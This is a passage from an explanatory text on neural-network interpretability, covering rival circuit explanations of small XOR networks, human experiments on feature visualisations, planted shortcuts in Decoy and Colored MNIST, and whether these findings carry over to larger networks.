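| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 0 |

On one account, E detects "at least one bright pixel", G detects "both bright", and the network answers "yes" when E's condition holds and G's doesn't. Another account reverses these roles by putting E's cutoff between 1 and 2, so that E detects "both bright", and G's between 0 and 1, so that G detects "at least one". Both accounts fit every activation in the table and give the right answer for every image.

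Swapping activations distinguishes the two accounts. If we set E to 1, its value on the image (1, 0), and leave G at 0, its value on the blank image, the output is 3, a "yes". The original account predicts this, because E has detected a bright pixel and G hasn't detected two bright pixels. The rival account predicts "no", because neither of its conditions holds.

In trained networks, swaps don't always show which explanation is correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. It was small enough for a program to try every possible circuit, meaning every subset of units and connections that links the inputs to the output. They searched for explanations in two ways.

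One search began with the circuits. The program deleted everything outside a circuit and checked whether the remainder still computed XOR perfectly, which 85 circuits did. It then looked for ways to label each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the unit's activations. It found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

The other search started with a procedure for computing XOR, such as "at least one, but not both", and looked for units that could hold its intermediate results. A placement of those results in particular units passed only if swapping activations between inputs always had the effect expected from the procedure. Méloux and colleagues tried only two procedures and found 159 placements that passed, with at least one for each procedure.

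The searches were repeated on networks trained to compute logic gates, with hidden layers of two to five units. The median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with procedures. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of accounts, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

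The study also included a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Its hidden layers had 128, 128, 3, 3 and 3 units, and Méloux and colleagues searched only the part from the first three-unit layer to the output. They found 3,209 circuits that worked. If the earlier layers contain a working circuit, it can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 working circuits.

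These counts exaggerate how much the accounts differ. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single connection, and so do two placements of the same procedure. The researchers counted circuits in the digit network without interpreting them, so the result doesn't show that "it detects loops" and "it detects slant" could be equally well-supported interpretations. The XOR result is more troubling because two different procedures passed the swapping test on the same network.

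Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different account because it uses one more unit. They think stricter tests could help, such as requiring an account to cover all the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. They also recommend checking an account against several criteria instead of maximising one score.

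One reply, set out in the paper itself, is that an account can be useful without being unique. On this pragmatic view, an account only has to help someone predict or control what the network does. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

The reply works well for the person with the eraser, who can use either of two accounts if both predict that opening the left side of the 8 would turn it into a 3. It works less well for an engineer who wants to repair the network by changing unit 2, because the accounts may predict different results. The engineer can then ablate the unit to find out what happens. Rival accounts are therefore most worrying when they predict different results for an intervention that nobody has tried. If they predict the same result for every edit to the drawing and every change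 to the activations, it makes little practical difference which one the engineer believes.

### Do pictures of units help people predict?

An account can also be correct without helping its readers. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much pictures of a feature map help people predict its activations in Inception-V1, a network for classifying photographs. In the main experiment, ten people saw reference images that activated a map very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

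People chose correctly 82% of the time when the reference images were constructed by activation maximisation, and 92% of the time when they were real photographs. Correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without references, people did little better than chance. In a second experiment, with 23 people, experts did no better than beginners. When people saw only one strongly activating reference, accuracy fell to 65% for a constructed image and 73% for a photograph.

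The constructed images clearly helped, but the task was easy. People only had to distinguish new photographs that activated the map very strongly from ones that activated it very weakly. They could also succeed by matching overall appearance, without knowing which part of the references activated the map.

Zimmermann and colleagues made this strategy less useful in their 2021 experiment. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. People had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more, which is close to asking what change would have altered the result. There were five conditions, with 50 online participants in each:

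| References shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Constructed images | 68% |
| Real photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66% to 67% |

Constructed images were no better than the alternatives, even though they are supposed to isolate the feature that causes the activation. People given any kind of reference did only six to eight percentage points better than people given none. Those without references may have beaten chance by assuming that covering the main object would matter more than covering the background.

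In a newer and much larger experiment, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*) again asked people to choose between two photographs. They tested 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks. With real photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Constructed images were less helpful for every network they were tested on.

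For two of the networks, the researchers then made the choice slightly harder by using photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the most extreme ones. Accuracy with constructed images dropped almost to chance, and accuracy with real photographs also fell sharply. This matters for explaining an ordinary drawing, because most drawings won't activate a given unit anywhere near its maximum.

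These experiments used photographs, and the available studies of people and MNIST classifiers tested something different. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, showed people a network's classifications and asked them to rate how correct each one was. Some people also saw an explanation made up of similar training images that had influenced the classification. The explanations changed only how people judged the network's errors. People who saw explanations rated the errors as more correct but still recognised that they were errors.

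*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) found the same effect in two experiments of this type with 349 people. It also reports that people trusted the classifier less as its error rate rose above 4%. A similar-looking training image can make a mistake seem reasonable, sometimes rightly. For example, someone who sees a half-closed 4 beside several 9s may learn why the network called it a 9. But people would give the same ratings if the images had merely made them more lenient, so the studies don't show that anyone could predict the next error.

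Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, repeated the task with 96 English speakers and added Kannada-MNIST, a set of digits in an Indian script the participants were unlikely to know. Each classification came with three similar training images. People identified 77% of the errors on MNIST but only 43% of those on Kannada-MNIST. Everyone saw explanations, so the study can't show how many errors people would have caught without them.

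People rated how helpful the explanations were on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations of Kannada errors averaged 3.71, slightly higher than the 3.49 for MNIST errors, although people missed more than half of the Kannada errors. Asking people whether an explanation helped is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they can do with it.

The 2021 covering task would be easy to adapt to a digit classifier. Participants could see an 8 and two copies, each with a different stroke erased, and predict which copy the network would call a 3. One of two groups would also see pictures of the hidden units. If both groups did equally well, the pictures would not have helped participants understand the decision, even if the strokes in them looked clear.

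### Planted shortcuts

Predicting the classifier's behaviour matters most when it gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Researchers can create such cases by planting a shortcut, a clue in the training images that indicates the label. Because they know the clue, they can check whether inspection reveals it.

Two altered versions of MNIST add a cue that helps predict the label in the training images but is unreliable in the test images. Decoy MNIST adds a small grey square to a corner of each image. The square's shade depends on the digit in the training images and is random in the test images. Colored MNIST usually has two classes, the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and shows each digit in red or green. The colour usually indicates the correct class in the training images and the wrong class in the test images.

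Colored MNIST is the harder case for heatmaps, because the colour and the strokes occupy the same pixels. Suppose a classifier adds up all the red in the image and subtracts all the green:

logit = Σ(red − green)

This classifier ignores shape. A red 7 with 100 fully lit pixels has a logit of 100. Gradient times input gives each of those pixels a score of 1 and every other pixel a score of 0, so the heatmap is a picture of the 7. Someone seeing it might conclude that the network had recognised the strokes. Changing the digit from red to green would correct that impression, because the logit would drop to −100.

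In Decoy MNIST, the square is separate from the digit, so a heatmap can reveal it. But gradient times input depends on the square's brightness. Suppose the square has a brightness of 1 in an image of a zero and 0.12 in an image of a nine, and the gradient there is 0.5 in both. Its pixels then score 0.5 in the zero and 0.06 in the nine. The heatmap for the nine might show mostly strokes even though the network is just as sensitive to the square.

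The way each method works suggests what it would show for a network that relies on the shortcut:

| Inspection | Decoy MNIST | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Weight images in a fully connected network | Structured weights in the corners, which are normally blank | Opposite weights for red and green, if the display separates them |
| First-layer convolutional filters | Little, because a filter has no fixed position | A colour preference, if the display separates the colours |
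| Gradient times input | The square, but faintly when it is dark | The digit's strokes |
| Top training images | Digits and squares together, so either could be the cause | Digits of one colour, which may also share a shape |
| Plot of a hidden layer, training images | Neat clusters of digits | Neat clusters of classes |
| Changing only the square or the colour | A different answer | A different answer |

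A plot of the hidden layer is more useful with the test images, where the clue no longer matches the label, because the points should group by shade or colour instead of by digit. But the user has to think of colouring the points by the clue, and a user who already suspects the clue could edit it in the images instead.

Birchfield measured the effect of a shortcut like the one in Decoy MNIST, using small colour photographs instead of digits. He trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from automobiles, with 300 images of each, and put a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every training image of an automobile. The network scored 98% on test images with the square and 63% on the same images without it. A network trained without the square scored 83.5% with it and 86.5% without it.

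He then checked how often the brightest point of a heatmap fell inside the marker's 25 pixels. One heatmap was the plain gradient. The other was Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map in a late layer by its average gradient, adds the maps up and keeps the positive values. For the network trained on the shortcut, the results were:

| Test images | Gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| With the marker | 96% | 100% |
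| Without the marker | 56% | 92% |

For the other network, the figure was 0% for both methods on marked images, so the marker's brightness alone did not attract the heatmaps. On images without the marker, highlighting in the corner shows sensitivity to a change that nobody had made. This is useful because it suggests an edit that should alter the answer.

The experiment is small, and Birchfield says in his preface that an AI model wrote the book with his prompting, so its figures are best treated as a demonstration to repeat. The test was also favourable, because the marker had a fixed position away from most of the object and Birchfield knew where to look. The same measurement would be useless for Colored MNIST, where the heatmap's brightest point would fall on the digit whether the network used colour or shape.

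### From digits to larger networks

Researchers disagree about how well success on digits carries over to larger networks. Several methods have worked beyond MNIST, which supports optimism. In 2025, researchers used eigenvectors to interpret a network for real-world digit images, and Tausani and colleagues applied their image search to ResNet50. Birchfield's heatmaps are another example, from 2026.

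These results show that researchers can adapt the tools, but none of the three comes with a complete explanation of a decision, as there was for the secret-rule network. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* noted in 2026 that one obstacle is the amount of computation needed to write out every interaction in a deep network.

None of the newer networks in Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 experiment was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1), the oldest in the comparison. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights and biases, and their training sets from one million to 400 million images. Larger networks might have been easier to interpret because they have more units, so each feature could have its own unit instead of sharing one. The result concerns single units, so it doesn't show whether directions found by other methods become clearer with size.

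Méloux and colleagues found that the number of accounts that passed their tests grew rapidly as networks got larger, which suggests that the problem gets worse with size. But the number fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, which suggests that a network with more to do has less spare capacity to support rival accounts. Large networks also do more, and experiments with at most five units per layer can't show which effect is stronger. The researchers accept that their toy networks differ drastically from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should demonstrate why.

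Failures to explain small networks are stronger evidence about larger ones than successes are. If an exhaustive search can't settle on one explanation of six hidden units, a partial search of a network with millions of units is unlikely to do so without stricter tests. A success on digits may depend on features that larger problems lack, such as centred drawings, blank backgrounds and a layer small enough to inspect unit by unit.

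A method can also fail for reasons specific to digit images. Yona and Greenfeld argued this about heatmaps that barely change with training on MNIST, where each image contains only one object. A method that fails on MNIST may therefore be worth testing again on images with several objects.
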